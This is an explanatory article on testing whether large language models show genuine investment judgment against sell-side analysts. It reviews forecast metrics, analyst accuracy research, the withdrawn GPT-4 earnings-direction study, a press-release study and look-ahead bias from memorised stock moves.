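# Whether large language models can exercise investment judgment, and how to test it against human analysts

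## What investment judgment is and how analysts are scored

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Banks, funds and private investors now use them for the work of professional analysts, including writing stock research, forecasting company earnings and placing trades. A model's recommendation may come from weighing evidence, or it may be a well-written summary of what others have published. Researchers can test which it is, but they first need to define judgment and estimate how good human analysts are.

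An ordinary earnings report helps explain the definition. On September 30, 2026, FactSet, an American financial data company, published its quarterly results. Sales rose 6.3% from a year earlier to $634.7 million, according to StockStory's *FactSet (NYSE:FDS) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q3 CY2026* (2026). Adjusted earnings per share (EPS), or profit divided by the number of shares, were $4.52, above the consensus (the average of analysts' published forecasts) of $4.35. For the coming fiscal year, however, management expected about $19.45 a share, 1.4% less than analysts did.

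A summary of this report repeats those figures and perhaps adds that the quarter was good and the outlook slightly weak. It makes no claims beyond the document, so a reader can check every line the same day. An analyst who writes that FactSet will earn $19.90 next year (an invented figure) goes beyond the document by predicting more than both management and the consensus, and readers can measure the error a year later. A recommendation to buy the shares also implies that they are worth more than their price, which requires a view of what other investors already expect. An analyst can forecast earnings accurately and still make a bad recommendation if the market expected the same earnings or better.

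People with much the same documents disagree at this last step. Earlier in the same fiscal year, MarketBeat's *FactSet Research Systems Inc. (NYSE:FDS) Given Average Recommendation of "Reduce" by Analysts* counted seventeen analysts following FactSet, of whom six rated it sell, nine hold, and two buy or strong buy.

Models already answer factual questions about financial reports about as well as careful people. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked twenty models six questions about each of 495 annual reports, including the company's total revenue and its growth rate. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, got 88.4% right, against 82.8% for human annotators who had weeks for the task and no deadline. The comparison slightly favors the models, because Spörer excluded cases where the search step failed to find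 the right passage but counted every kind of human mistake. The test doesn't measure investment judgment, since every answer was somewhere in the report.

Investment judgment is a committed estimate or choice about an uncertain investment outcome that responds to the relevant evidence in proportion to its importance. A note that only lists reasons for and against does not qualify because it does not commit to an estimate or choice. A "buy" recommendation does not qualify if it would have been the same whatever the documents contained, or if a trivial detail changes it.

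### Two kinds of test

An outcome test scores forecasts or recommendations against what later happened. A process test changes the evidence given to a model and checks whether its conclusion changes as it should. In the FactSet report, for example, a tester might lower management's expected earnings from $19.45 to $17 and change nothing else. The model's estimate for the year should then fall substantially. If the tester changes only the date of the conference call, the estimate should stay the same.

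A model can pass an outcome test and fail a process test, or the reverse. If it answers "buy" to every report, its recommendations will look good in a year when most stocks rise, even though they never respond to changes in the earnings outlook. Another model might cut its estimate by a sensible amount whenever the outlook worsens and still do badly, because its initial estimate was too high or an unforeseeable event hit the company. Outcome tests need many forecasts before luck averages out. Process tests give an answer at once, but somebody has to decide beforehand how a model should respond to the changed evidence, and competent people would disagree about that on many investment questions.

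According to the Financial Times' *Does Investment Research Make Sense in the Age of AI?*, the market strategist Byron Wien held that the best research is a non-consensus recommendation that turns out to be right. This test judges research by its outcome and usefully gives no credit for repeating the majority view. One correct non-consensus call proves little, though, because among enough people making unusual calls, some will be right by chance.

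Native judgment is the judgment that the general-purpose model itself supplies, and the term has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a tester gives the bare model the evidence and nothing else. On the weak reading, the model keeps its whole working environment, with data feeds, a search tool, spreadsheets, written rules and perhaps a person who corrects its drafts, and the credit goes to the combination. An investor deciding whether to buy a research product cares about the weak reading. Human analysts are also judged with their tools, such as data terminals, available to them. But a good result on the weak reading may owe little to the model. If the system's rules exclude heavily indebted companies and those companies then collapse, the judgment came from the person who wrote the rules. To find the model's contribution, a tester has to keep the data and rules and replace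 the model with something simpler.

### The argument over fluency

Some researchers argue that language models have no judgment for such a test to find. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, made this case in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* in May 2026. He and his colleagues had 50 people and six models rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to the people's. But the people appealed to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' explanations, by his analysis, followed patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together. "Where a human judges, a model correlates," he writes. He uses the term "epistemia" for the mistake of taking plausible wording for knowledge, which he says readers make because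 people are primed to trust fluency.

For stocks, the worry is that a model trained on thousands of research notes can imitate a convincing "buy" recommendation without understanding the company's business.

The usual reply is that investors have always scored human judgment by its results too. A fund manager looks at an analyst's forecasts and how they turned out, and neither knows nor much needs to know what goes on in the analyst's head. Analysts also work largely from text and numbers, and most of them have never run the kind of company they write about. On this view, judgment is something a person or a program does, well or badly. The definition given above deliberately treats judgment this way and leaves open whether the model understands anything.

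The reply does not answer all of Quattrociocchi's points. His claim that a model cannot revise a belief or check its output against the world is partly about behavior, so testers can examine it by changing the facts and seeing how the model responds. (A model with a search tool can compare its output with a filing, so the claim counts more against the strong reading of native judgment than against the weak one.) On his account, if a model only follows the usual associations between words, it should go wrong when familiar language and the facts support different conclusions, for example when a cheerful report contains one ruinous footnote. Good average results in ordinary cases would not refute that prediction. His warning about readers also holds regardless of what models are, so a panel's liking for a well-written report is poor evidence that its recommendation is sound.

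### Training and the cutoff date

How developers train these models affects what a test on past data can show. They start with an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, news and company filings. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and after each prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

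A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 was very likely trained on text about how particular stocks performed in 2023. If a tester runs a backtest, which simulates a strategy on past data, and asks the model to "forecast" 2023, the model may be reproducing the answer from its training data. The resulting inflation of the test score is called look-ahead bias. Published test questions and answers can also end up in training data, so Spörer kept them off the public web until release.

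### What analysts produce and how to score it

Sell-side analysts work for brokers and investment banks and publish research for clients. Each usually follows a group of companies in one industry. For every company, the analyst issues forecasts of earnings per share (EPS) for the coming quarters and years, a target price (an estimate of the share price in twelve months), and a rating such as buy, hold or sell. Buy-side analysts work for the funds that own the shares. Their advice stays inside the firm, which uses it to decide how much to hold. Most research on analysts' accuracy therefore concerns the sell side, whose forecasts are public, and a headline that a model "beat analysts" normally means it beat the sell-side consensus.

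The forecast error is F − A, where F is the forecast and A is the actual result. The average error over many forecasts measures bias, and the average of the absolute error, |F − A|, measures accuracy. For FactSet's quarter, the consensus error was $4.35 − $4.52, or −$0.17 a share.

To compare forecast errors across companies, researchers divide them by a measure such as actual earnings or share price. Dividing by actual earnings gives absurd percentages when earnings are close to zero. *A re-examination of analysts’ superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010) found that almost 32% of analysts' errors 35 months ahead were larger than the earnings themselves, so it used share price instead.

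Three other scores recur in tests of models:

- Directional accuracy = the number of forecasts with the right sign of change ÷ the number of forecasts.
- Brier score = the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.
- Information coefficient = the correlation, across companies, between forecasts and outcomes. It runs from −1 to 1, and investors often compute it on ranks.

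Take four invented companies that each earned $2.00 a share last year and whose shares each cost $40.

| Company | Forecast EPS | Stated probability of a rise | Actual EPS | Stock return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 80% | 2.30 | −5% |
| B | 2.10 | 60% | 1.90 | +10% |
| C | 1.90 | 30% | 1.70 | −15% |
| D | 2.40 | 90% | 2.20 | +5% |

The errors are −0.10, +0.20, +0.20 and +0.20. Their average is +$0.125, so this forecaster is optimistic. The average absolute error is $0.175, or 0.44% of the share price, compared with $0.225 for predicting no change for every company. The forecaster got the direction right for A, C and D, which is 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for always saying "up". The Brier score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 0.125. Poor calibration, the mismatch between stated confidence and how often forecasts prove right, worsens this score.

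The information coefficient, calculated on ranks, is 0.8 for earnings but only 0.4 for stock returns, largely because Company B's shares rose even though its earnings fell. This happens when investors had expected worse. For real stocks, the coefficients on returns are far smaller, commonly a few hundredths.

These scores mean little without a baseline to compare them with, such as a simple rule that needs no judgment, like always predicting "up" or predicting the same result as last year.

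### How accurate human analysts are

The baseline that researchers have used longest against analysts is the random walk, which forecasts that a company will earn what it earned last year. Bradshaw and colleagues set it against the consensus for American companies from 1983 to 2008, using a simple measure of the analysts' advantage:

(|last year's EPS − actual EPS| − |forecast EPS − actual EPS|) ÷ share price

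In the month of the earnings announcement, analysts were more accurate than the random walk by 282 basis points, or 2.82% of the share price. Eleven months before the announcement, they were more accurate by only 35 basis points. At 22 and 23 months before, the random walk was slightly more accurate, by 7 and 14 basis points, and for small companies at 23 months it was more accurate by almost 1.5% of the share price.

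Much of analysts' large advantage close to the announcement comes from timing. By then a company has published three of its four quarters, while the random walk still uses last year's figure. When Bradshaw and colleagues let the random walk use the latest four quarters instead, the analysts' best margin at any horizon shrank from 282 basis points to 62. Beating an old annual number is similarly weak evidence of skill for a model that receives fresh quarterly figures.

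Analysts' advantage over the random walk depended on the direction of their forecast. Eleven months ahead, it was less than one basis point in the 59,086 cases where they predicted a rise in earnings, and 209 basis points in the 11,789 cases where they predicted a fall. Analysts seldom forecast bad news, but when they do, they tend to have useful information. In the published version of the study, *A Re-Examination of Analysts’ Superiority over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings*, Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012) added that simply extrapolating the analysts' one-year forecasts gave the most accurate estimates two and three years out.

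Optimism explains part of this. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) measured it from 1986 to 2019. The average forecast was $0.028 a share too high one quarter ahead and $0.384 too high two years ahead, where actual earnings averaged about $1.39. According to FactSet, forecasts made at the start of each year for the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, overestimated annual earnings by an average of 6.2% over 2000–2024, but by only 0.6% for 2024.

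Just before results come out, the pattern reverses, at least for large companies. MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported were above consensus, against a five-year average of 78%. MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026) puts the average margin over five years at 7.5%, though it was only 2.7% that quarter. One explanation, which van Binsbergen and colleagues attribute to earlier work, is that analysts start high and lower their forecasts until the company can beat them. A model that always predicted "will beat consensus" would have been right nearly four times out of five over those five years.

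A statistical program can easily correct predictable errors. Van Binsbergen and colleagues trained one on accounts, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts, and its two-year-ahead forecasts had an average squared error about 6% lower than the analysts'. The analysts' forecasts were among its most important inputs, so the analysts had supplied information that the public data lacked. However, *Expectations Matter* found that 80% of the machine-learning forecasts it evaluated failed to beat analysts, and that the best one succeeded by correcting for biases that were visible in advance. A language model could also beat the consensus forecast by lowering it to correct for such biases, which would improve accuracy but require very little judgment about any particular company.

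Analysts also herd, meaning they keep their forecasts close to one another's. The evidence is that forecasts for a company differ much less from each other than from the actual result. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, examined both herding and optimism, and found that optimism was weaker for larger companies and very small around 1994 and 2003. Because of herding, twenty published forecasts amount to far fewer than twenty independent opinions, and a model that merely repeats the consensus will look like a competent analyst.

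Conflicts of interest are the most familiar explanation for the optimism. Investment banks earn fees from the companies their analysts rate, brokers earn commissions when clients trade, and analysts who annoy a company's management may lose access to it. If these conflicts fully explained the optimism, analysts at independent firms should do better, but the evidence is mixed. *Independent Analysts’ Estimates of Firm Value* reviews earlier studies, which found that independent analysts' buy recommendations outperformed those of investment-bank analysts. But the independents did worse across all recommendations and forecast earnings less accurately.

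### Target prices, recommendations and luck

Target prices are a harder test than earnings forecasts, and analysts' record on them is weaker. *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013) examined target prices from 2000 to 2009. Share prices met 38% of the targets at the end of twelve months and 64% at some point during the twelve months, so a tester has to decide in advance which rule defines success. The absolute error averaged 45%.

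The errors partly cancel across the whole index. FactSet found that targets for the S&P 500 were 5.9% too high on average over twenty years, but too low in five of the six years from 2019 to 2024. Butters (2026) calculated in *Industry Analysts Project 21% Increase in S&P 500 Price* that the targets in June 2026 together implied a rise of 21.2% within twelve months.

Ratings lean the same way. In *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, Butters (2026) classed 59.4% of 12,840 ratings on S&P 500 stocks that month as buy and 4.9% as sell. Even so, the ranking of stocks within those ratings has carried some information. In *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?*, buying the stocks with the best consensus ratings or selling short those with the worst, and adjusting the holdings daily, earned more than 4% a year in abnormal returns. Abnormal return, or alpha, is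 the part of a return not explained by exposure to the market and to common styles of stock. After trading costs, it was not reliably above zero.

The averages also hide some very bad years. *Prophets and Losses*, by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, reports that in 2000 the stocks analysts rated lowest beat the market by an annualized 48.66%, while those they rated highest trailed it by 31.20%. A test of a model that covers only one or two years could fall in a year that bad for analysts, or in an unusually good one.

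Researchers still dispute whether some analysts are consistently better than others. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, studied about 460,000 forecasts by 2,810 analysts of American companies from 2012 to 2019. For each company, year and horizon, they randomly shuffled the forecast errors among the analysts, which removes the effect of individual skill but preserves the difficulty of the forecasts. The spread of good and bad records was almost the same after shuffling, and the best real records were slightly worse than chance alone would produce.

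Other researchers find persistent differences. Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker (2012), in *Target Price Accuracy*, found in 16 countries that analysts with better past targets went on to set better ones. *Are stars opinions worth more* found that analysts whom institutional investors had voted into the top ranks made better buy recommendations afterwards. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang also found persistence, but too little to matter much economically. These results can all be true, because shuffling compares whole distributions and can easily miss a small, steady advantage. It also compares analysts only with each other, so it cannot show whether the profession as a whole adds anything. It does show that a single outstanding record proves little when thousands of people are forecasting, and the same caution applies to the best of twenty models.

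## GPT-4 against analysts on the direction of earnings

In May 2024, news outlets began reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4 had beaten financial analysts at predicting whether companies' earnings would rise or fall. The claim came from *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, a paper by three accounting researchers at the University of Chicago (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024). They gave GPT-4 the accounts of thousands of companies, without names or dates, and asked it to predict the direction of each company's earnings in the following year. GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, and the analysts about 53%. An author has since withdrawn the paper, and another study of GPT-4 found that analysts did far better than the model. Most of the disagreement comes from details of the studies' design, starting with what information the model was given.

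### The statements and the prompt

The accounts came from Compustat, a database of company financial data, and covered fiscal years 1968 to 2021. Kim and colleagues used 150,678 annual observations from 15,401 companies. They kept only companies with a fiscal year ending on December 31, assets above $1 million and a share price above $1.

For each observation, GPT-4 received a balance sheet and an income statement, both rebuilt in a layout that was the same for every company. The balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes on a given day, covered two years. The income statement, which runs from sales down to profit, covered three. Labels such as t and t−1 replaced the years. The model was not given the company's industry, its share price or any text from management. It was not trained on the task, and it processed one company at a time.

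The researchers tried two prompts on a version of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024. The simple prompt presented the statements and asked for the direction of earnings. The other was a chain-of-thought prompt, meaning one that tells a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It told GPT-4 to act as a financial analyst and to do four things:

1. Describe notable changes in the statements.
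2. Compute financial ratios of its own choosing, stating each formula first.
3. Interpret the ratios in economic terms.
4. Combine all this into a prediction of "increase" or "decrease", with a paragraph of reasons.

The model also had to call the expected change large, moderate or small, and to state its confidence between 0 and 1.

An invented company shows how this works. The figures are in millions of dollars.

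| | t−2 | t−1 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 400 | 440 | 480 |
| Cost of goods sold | 240 | 267 | 305 |
| Selling and administrative costs | 90 | 98 | 105 |
| Operating income | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Interest | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Tax | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Net income | 48 | 51 | 45 |
| Cash | | 40 | 20 |
| Owed by customers | | 55 | 80 |
| Inventory | | 60 | 95 |
| Property and equipment | | 245 | 265 |
| Total assets | | 400 | 460 |
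| Due within a year | | 80 | 115 |
| Long-term debt | | 110 | 130 |
| Shareholders' equity | | 210 | 215 |

In the first step, a model should identify a 9% rise in sales, a 12% fall in net income and a 58% rise in inventory. In the second, it might compute the operating margin (operating income ÷ sales), which fell from 17.0% to 14.6%, and inventory turnover (cost of goods sold ÷ inventory), which fell from 4.45 to 3.21. The current ratio (current assets ÷ debts due within a year) fell from 1.94 to 1.70. The third step interprets these numbers. The company earns less on each dollar of sales, and unsold goods are piling up, so it may soon have to cut prices. The fourth step might predict a moderate decrease in earnings, with a confidence of 0.7.

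That reading is reasonable, but the company could also have stocked up for a product launch that management described in detail on its last conference call. An analyst would know this and might forecast a rise in earnings. The statements alone don't show which reading is right, so the exercise calls for some judgment, and nobody should expect accuracy near 100%.

### How the analysts scored

To compare GPT-4 with people, Kim and colleagues used the 39,533 observations from 1983 to 2021 that had forecasts from at least three analysts. They counted the median forecast for the coming year as a prediction of "increase" if it was above the earnings just reported. The last row of the table below follows from the share of cases in which earnings actually rose.

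| Method | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Repeat last year's direction | 49.11% |
| Analysts, in the first month after results | 52.71% |
| Analysts, after one to three months | 55.95% |
| Analysts, after four to six months | 56.68% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.35% |
| Always predict "increase" | 56.3% |

The baseline in the last row is to answer "increase" every time, which requires no knowledge of the companies. It would have beaten the analysts' first-month forecasts by more than three percentage points and roughly tied with forecasts made half a year later. GPT-4 beat this baseline by four points, so nearly half of its 7.6-point lead over the analysts comes from their scoring below the baseline. Four points over nearly 40,000 cases is still a real edge, if the figures are right.

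The researchers also reported the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted increases that were correct with the share of actual increases that the method caught. GPT-4 scored 60.9% and the analysts 54.5%. Always answering "increase" would score 72%, so a high F1 score does not show skill here.

A score below that of a constant answer is odd for professionals, and there are several possible reasons for it.

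One problem is that the analysts' forecasts were scored using a different definition of earnings. Analysts mostly forecast "street" earnings, which are adjusted to leave out items such as restructuring costs. FactSet's $4.52 a share was a street figure. Kim and colleagues predicted the direction of earnings by comparing the analysts' forecasts with the previous year's street earnings, then checked it against the change in earnings under official accounting rules (GAAP). If a company's adjusted profit rises as forecast but a large write-off lowers its GAAP profit, this method counts the analyst's correct forecast as wrong.

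The researchers reported that the two kinds of earnings moved in the same direction about 90% of the time, and that scoring analysts against street earnings slightly lowered their score. When they dropped the roughly 12% of cases in which the directions differed, analysts scored 53.15% and GPT-4 scored 60.15%, so the mismatch can't account for GPT-4's lead.

The analysts mostly had the advantage in timing and information. They made their first-month forecasts after the company had announced its results, and they could also read management's commentary and follow the industry and the economy. By the later dates, they had one or two new quarterly reports. But companies often publish complete accounts some time after the first announcement, so an analyst who issued a forecast within days may not have had the full balance sheet that GPT-4 saw. The database may also hold figures that companies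 corrected later. Removing observations with material restatements left GPT-4 at 59.54% and analysts at 52.92%.

The task suited GPT-4 better because it had to predict only a direction, whereas analysts estimated amounts that were then converted into directions. An analyst who forecasts $2.01 for a company that earned $2.00 last year is predicting almost no change, but the forecast is recorded as an "increase". If the company earns $1.99, the forecast counts as wrong despite being two cents off. A forecast of $3.00 counts as right if the company earns $2.10, despite being 90 cents off. An analyst can therefore estimate amounts quite accurately and still score poorly on direction, especially for companies with stable earnings.

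The analysts' predictions in this sample also look unusual compared with earlier research. In the data of Bradshaw and colleagues, which end in 2008, analysts predicted a rise in 83% of the forecasts they made eleven months before the announcement. In the Chicago data, analysts predicted a rise only 51.8% of the time at about the same distance. The periods and the rules for including companies differ, but that doesn't obviously explain so large a gap. Analysts' best-documented habit is optimism early in the year, so the 52.71% figure needs to be checked independently before anyone relies on it.

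SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that GPT-4 had surpassed the best human analysts, but Kim and colleagues' headline comparison was with the median forecast. They also looked separately at the fifth of analysts with the smallest errors in the previous year. These analysts got 56.75% right in the first month, about halfway between the median forecast and GPT-4.

### What the analysts added

Analysts and the model also made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated how a company's characteristics affected the chance of a wrong prediction. If the company had just reported a loss, the chance of error rose by 19 percentage points for GPT-4 and by 14 for the analysts. Volatile earnings and small size also raised the model's chance of error more than the analysts'. This would be expected if analysts know why a company lost money and whether the cause will last.

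The researchers then used both sets of predictions together to explain the actual changes in earnings. Each set still helped after accounting for the other, so the analysts knew something that the two statements did not contain. How much each contributed depended on the company. In the quarter of cases where company characteristics suggested that analysts' forecasts would be least biased, a predicted increase from analysts was associated with a 17.5 percentage point higher chance of an actual increase, compared with 7.5 points for GPT-4. In the most biased quarter, the figures were 9.3 points for analysts and 34.1 for GPT-4. The same pattern appeared when the researchers grouped companies by how much analysts disagreed.

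These results fit the modest view that the model has an advantage where analysts are predictably wrong, because it reads the accounts without their habits or incentives. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found much the same advantage with an earlier statistical program.

### A trained network with the same score

The second benchmark was a neural network, a statistical program that learns patterns from examples. Kim and colleagues gave it 59 standard accounting variables. For each year's predictions, they retrained it on data from the previous five years, so it never learned from the outcomes it had to predict. It had no language ability, general knowledge or understanding of business.

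Over the full sample, the network got 60.45% right and GPT-4 got 60.31%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A version of the network that used only items from the same two statements got 60.12%. Stepwise logistic regression, an older statistical method, got 52.94%. Always answering "increase" would have been right 55.5% of the time.

GPT-4 had no examples of the task and still matched a program built for it, which is impressive for a general-purpose model. But that program is only a small pattern-finder, so 60% accuracy on this task doesn't prove judgment in any richer sense. The accounts contain some predictable patterns, such as the tendency of unusually low profits to recover, and both methods may simply pick up most of them.

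GPT-4 lost less accuracy than the network on small and loss-making companies, perhaps because such cases are rare in five years of training examples and common in the books and articles GPT-4 learned from. But the published figures comparing the two are inconsistent. In the year-by-year results in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 is ahead of the network in all 54 years, by an average of 0.9 points, yet in the overall result the network with 59 variables is slightly ahead. The network can't trail in every year and lead overall on the same cases, so the two sets of figures must come from different cases or different versions of the network, or one of them contains an error.

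Kim and colleagues also tried other language models on a random fifth of the sample. GPT-4 was right 61.05% of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 59.15% and the older GPT-3.5 52.29%. GPT-4 and Gemini gave opposite answers in about 6% of cases. Given their accuracy, both were wrong in about 37% of cases, so their agreement was very little evidence that an answer was right.

### Whether the written analysis mattered

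The step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 52.33% to 60.35%. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to useful insights that the model derives as it writes about trends and ratios. To test this, they converted GPT-4's written analyses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a new network to predict earnings from these alone. The network was right 58.95% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4.

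They then removed one part of the text at a time. Accuracy fell to 55.65% without the ratio analysis and to 57.11% without the trend analysis, but hardly changed without the final paragraph of reasons (58.88%). A network given both the text and the accounting figures reached 63.16%, the best result in the paper.

The model's text therefore contained information about future earnings. This doesn't establish that the model reasoned from the text to its answer, because the text describes the accounts, and any faithful description of them would help a trained network. The last paragraph of the text, which explains the recommendation, added almost nothing to what the ratios and trends already contained. That finding is useful to anyone who reads model-written research, because a reader would naturally use the explanation to judge the recommendation.

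GPT-4's predictions were slightly more accurate when it reported more confidence. The quarter with the highest reported confidence were right 62.44% of the time, and the quarter with the lowest were right 59.86% of the time. The gap was somewhat wider, 63.15% against 58.54%, when predictions were ranked by the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which users normally don't see.

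### Memory and arithmetic

Nearly all the earnings in the test were public before GPT-4's training ended, so look-ahead bias was possible if the model recognized companies from their figures. Kim and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

They first asked GPT-4 for ten guesses at the company and one at the year for each of 10,000 statements. It named the company correctly in 0.07% of cases and mostly repeated the same famous names, such as Tesla, Facebook and Amazon. It got the year right 2.95% of the time. Because it answered 2020 or 2021 in 96% of cases, it would have been right about 3.3% of the time by chance. A smaller trial of 500 statements with the step-by-step prompt did no better.

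They also looked at years in which hindsight would have helped most. If GPT-4 had identified accounts as being from 2007, it could have predicted falling profits almost everywhere. But its accuracy dropped to 51% for fiscal 2008, 49% for 2009 and 50% for 2020, about as much as the neural network's.

The best check used earnings for 2023, which companies reported in early 2024, after GPT-4's training cutoff of April 2023. The researchers gave the model the accounts for 2022 and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. GPT-4 was right 58.96% of the time, compared with 59.10% for the neural network and 53.06% for analysts. OpenAI's documentation later gave a cutoff of December 2023 for the newest version, which was still before companies reported their earnings, and an earlier version with a confirmed April cutoff performed similarly.

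This is fairly strong evidence that memory did not produce the whole result. But it covers only one year, and because companies' earnings move together with the economy, it provides much less evidence than thousands of independent trials would. The naming test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may fail to name a company and still lean toward the right answer because the figures are familiar. Kim and colleagues describe removing names and dates and standardizing the layout, but not changing the amounts, and large companies' exact sales and profits appear in many documents. Multiplying every figure in a statement by, say, 1.37 would preserve all the ratios and break any match with memorized numbers.

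Bradford Levy, another accounting researcher, challenged this line of work with experiments on look-ahead bias and numerical reasoning. Models of that generation processed numbers as pieces of text and could get simple arithmetic wrong. In the invented example, a model that miscalculated inventory turnover as rising would produce the opposite conclusion about the company's unsold goods. If GPT-4 often made such errors and still predicted well, its accuracy did not come from the ratios, and the paper's explanation of its success would be wrong even if the 60% figure were correct. A tester can check this without new forecasts by recomputing the ratios in each answer and seeing whether the predictions are less accurate where the arithmetic is wrong.

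### The trading results

Kim and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's predictions could have earned money. On June 30 of each year, about three months after companies had published their results, they built a portfolio and held it for a year. It consisted of shares in the tenth of companies for which GPT-4 predicted a moderate or large increase in earnings with the highest word probabilities, and short positions in the tenth for which it predicted a decrease with the highest probabilities.

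The Sharpe ratio measures performance as the average return above a risk-free investment, divided by how much the return varies. With the same amount in each stock, the GPT-4 portfolio had a ratio of 3.36, against 2.54 for the neural network. When larger companies got proportionally more money, the neural network did better, with 1.79 against 1.47 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 portfolio earned an alpha of 0.84% a month with equal weights and 0.37% when weighted by company size.

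A Sharpe ratio of 3.36 over more than fifty years is extraordinarily high, since the American stock market's long-run ratio is about 0.4 or 0.5. Most of the advantage came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and often hard to borrow for a short sale. Deducting 0.10% for trading costs lowered the equal-weighted ratio to 2.84 and the size-weighted one to 0.95, and real costs in small stocks can be many times higher. The portfolio also ran from 1968 to 2021, entirely within the period covered by GPT-4's training data. The clean test on 2023 earnings did not include returns, so the trading results are the least secure part of the paper.

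### The withdrawal

The preprint server arXiv lists the study's latest version, from February 2025, as withdrawn by an author. The last full text available is the November 2024 draft. The European research network SUERF also withdrew its policy brief on the same research, by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, at the author's request. SUERF describes the brief as "temporarily withdrawn for revision".

The same three researchers withdrew a different paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), in October 2025 and did give a reason. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents explained stock market reactions better than the originals did. According to the withdrawal notice, a co-author tried to replicate the key results independently, and the analyses did not support them. The notice does not mention the earnings study, so it is not evidence that the earnings results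 failed in the same way.

The withdrawal means the authors no longer offer the paper as a finished result, so people should stop citing "60% against 53%" as an established fact. It doesn't show which numbers are wrong, if any are. The design is still useful, and other researchers can rerun the study because anyone with access to the databases can get the accounts and the outcomes.

### The same question with press releases

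Li, Shen, Tu and Zhou tested GPT-4 Turbo on earnings press releases, which are closer to what analysts read on the day of an announcement. The 7,114 releases came from 1,000 companies and were issued around the model's training cutoff. Each contains management's own account of the results along with selected figures, so the model had to pick out what mattered from a document written to make a good impression.

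GPT-4's numerical forecasts implied the right direction for earnings 49.3% of the time. When asked for the direction outright, it was right 47.7% of the time. Both scores are below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Analysts were right 71.1% of the time.

The model's errors were lower where it chose to rely on the metrics that analysts use for the company. This suggests that it failed partly because it had trouble picking the relevant facts, a skill close to the center of investment judgment. The finding is a correlation, though, and companies with well-known metrics may be easier to forecast. The model was also no less confident about press releases issued after the cutoff, although a well-calibrated forecaster should be less sure about a period it has read nothing about.

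The result had some precedent in a 2023 paper by Li, Tu and Zhou, which Kim and colleagues themselves cited. In that paper, GPT, working from earnings press releases, forecast earnings less accurately than sell-side analysts did.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ more on the analysts than on GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 11 points higher in the Chicago study than in the press-release study, but the analysts scored 18 points lower. Analysts' skill did not change that much between the two samples, so the gap must come largely from how the researchers defined earnings, how far ahead the forecasts were, and how a forecast in dollars was converted into an "up" or a "down". Which side scores higher depends on these choices at least as much as on the model.

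On the model's side, the prompt could explain much of the difference. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 scored only 52.33% in the Chicago study, within about five points of both scores on press releases. If the four steps raised its score to 60%, the model needed a procedure that people had worked out in advance. The 60% would then be evidence for native judgment only on the weak reading, in which the model works with rules that someone else wrote.

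The documents may also matter. Given only two financial statements in a fixed layout, a model can do little except compare numbers. A press release has a headline, a favorable selection of figures and several versions of profit, any of which could mislead a model that follows the tone of the text. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 was decent at analyzing accounts but poor at judging how management presented them, so the added information made it perform worse. Analysts get the same press releases but have years of practice in discounting them.

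Memory is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the two studies. Most of the Chicago sample fell within GPT-4's training period, while the press releases dated from around its end, so memory could have raised accuracy more in the Chicago study. But even without hindsight, GPT-4 was 58.96% accurate on 2023 earnings in that study, still higher than in the press-release study.

A direct way to separate these explanations would be to give one model both kinds of document for the same companies on the same dates, with both prompts, and to score it and the analysts on a single definition of earnings. The model should also be current. GPT-4 Turbo was nearly three years old by late 2026, and in the Chicago study the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone raised the score by almost nine points. Newer models are far better at arithmetic and at working through long problems without a prescribed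 list of steps. These improvements could remove the weaknesses Levy pointed to, although better arithmetic would help less if a model picks the wrong figures from a press release.

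## How much models remember about past markets

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares traded about 318% higher the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If the same model is shown the Kodak headline in a backtest and correctly classifies the news as good, its answer is poor evidence that it can assess a loan, because it may be recalling the price rise.

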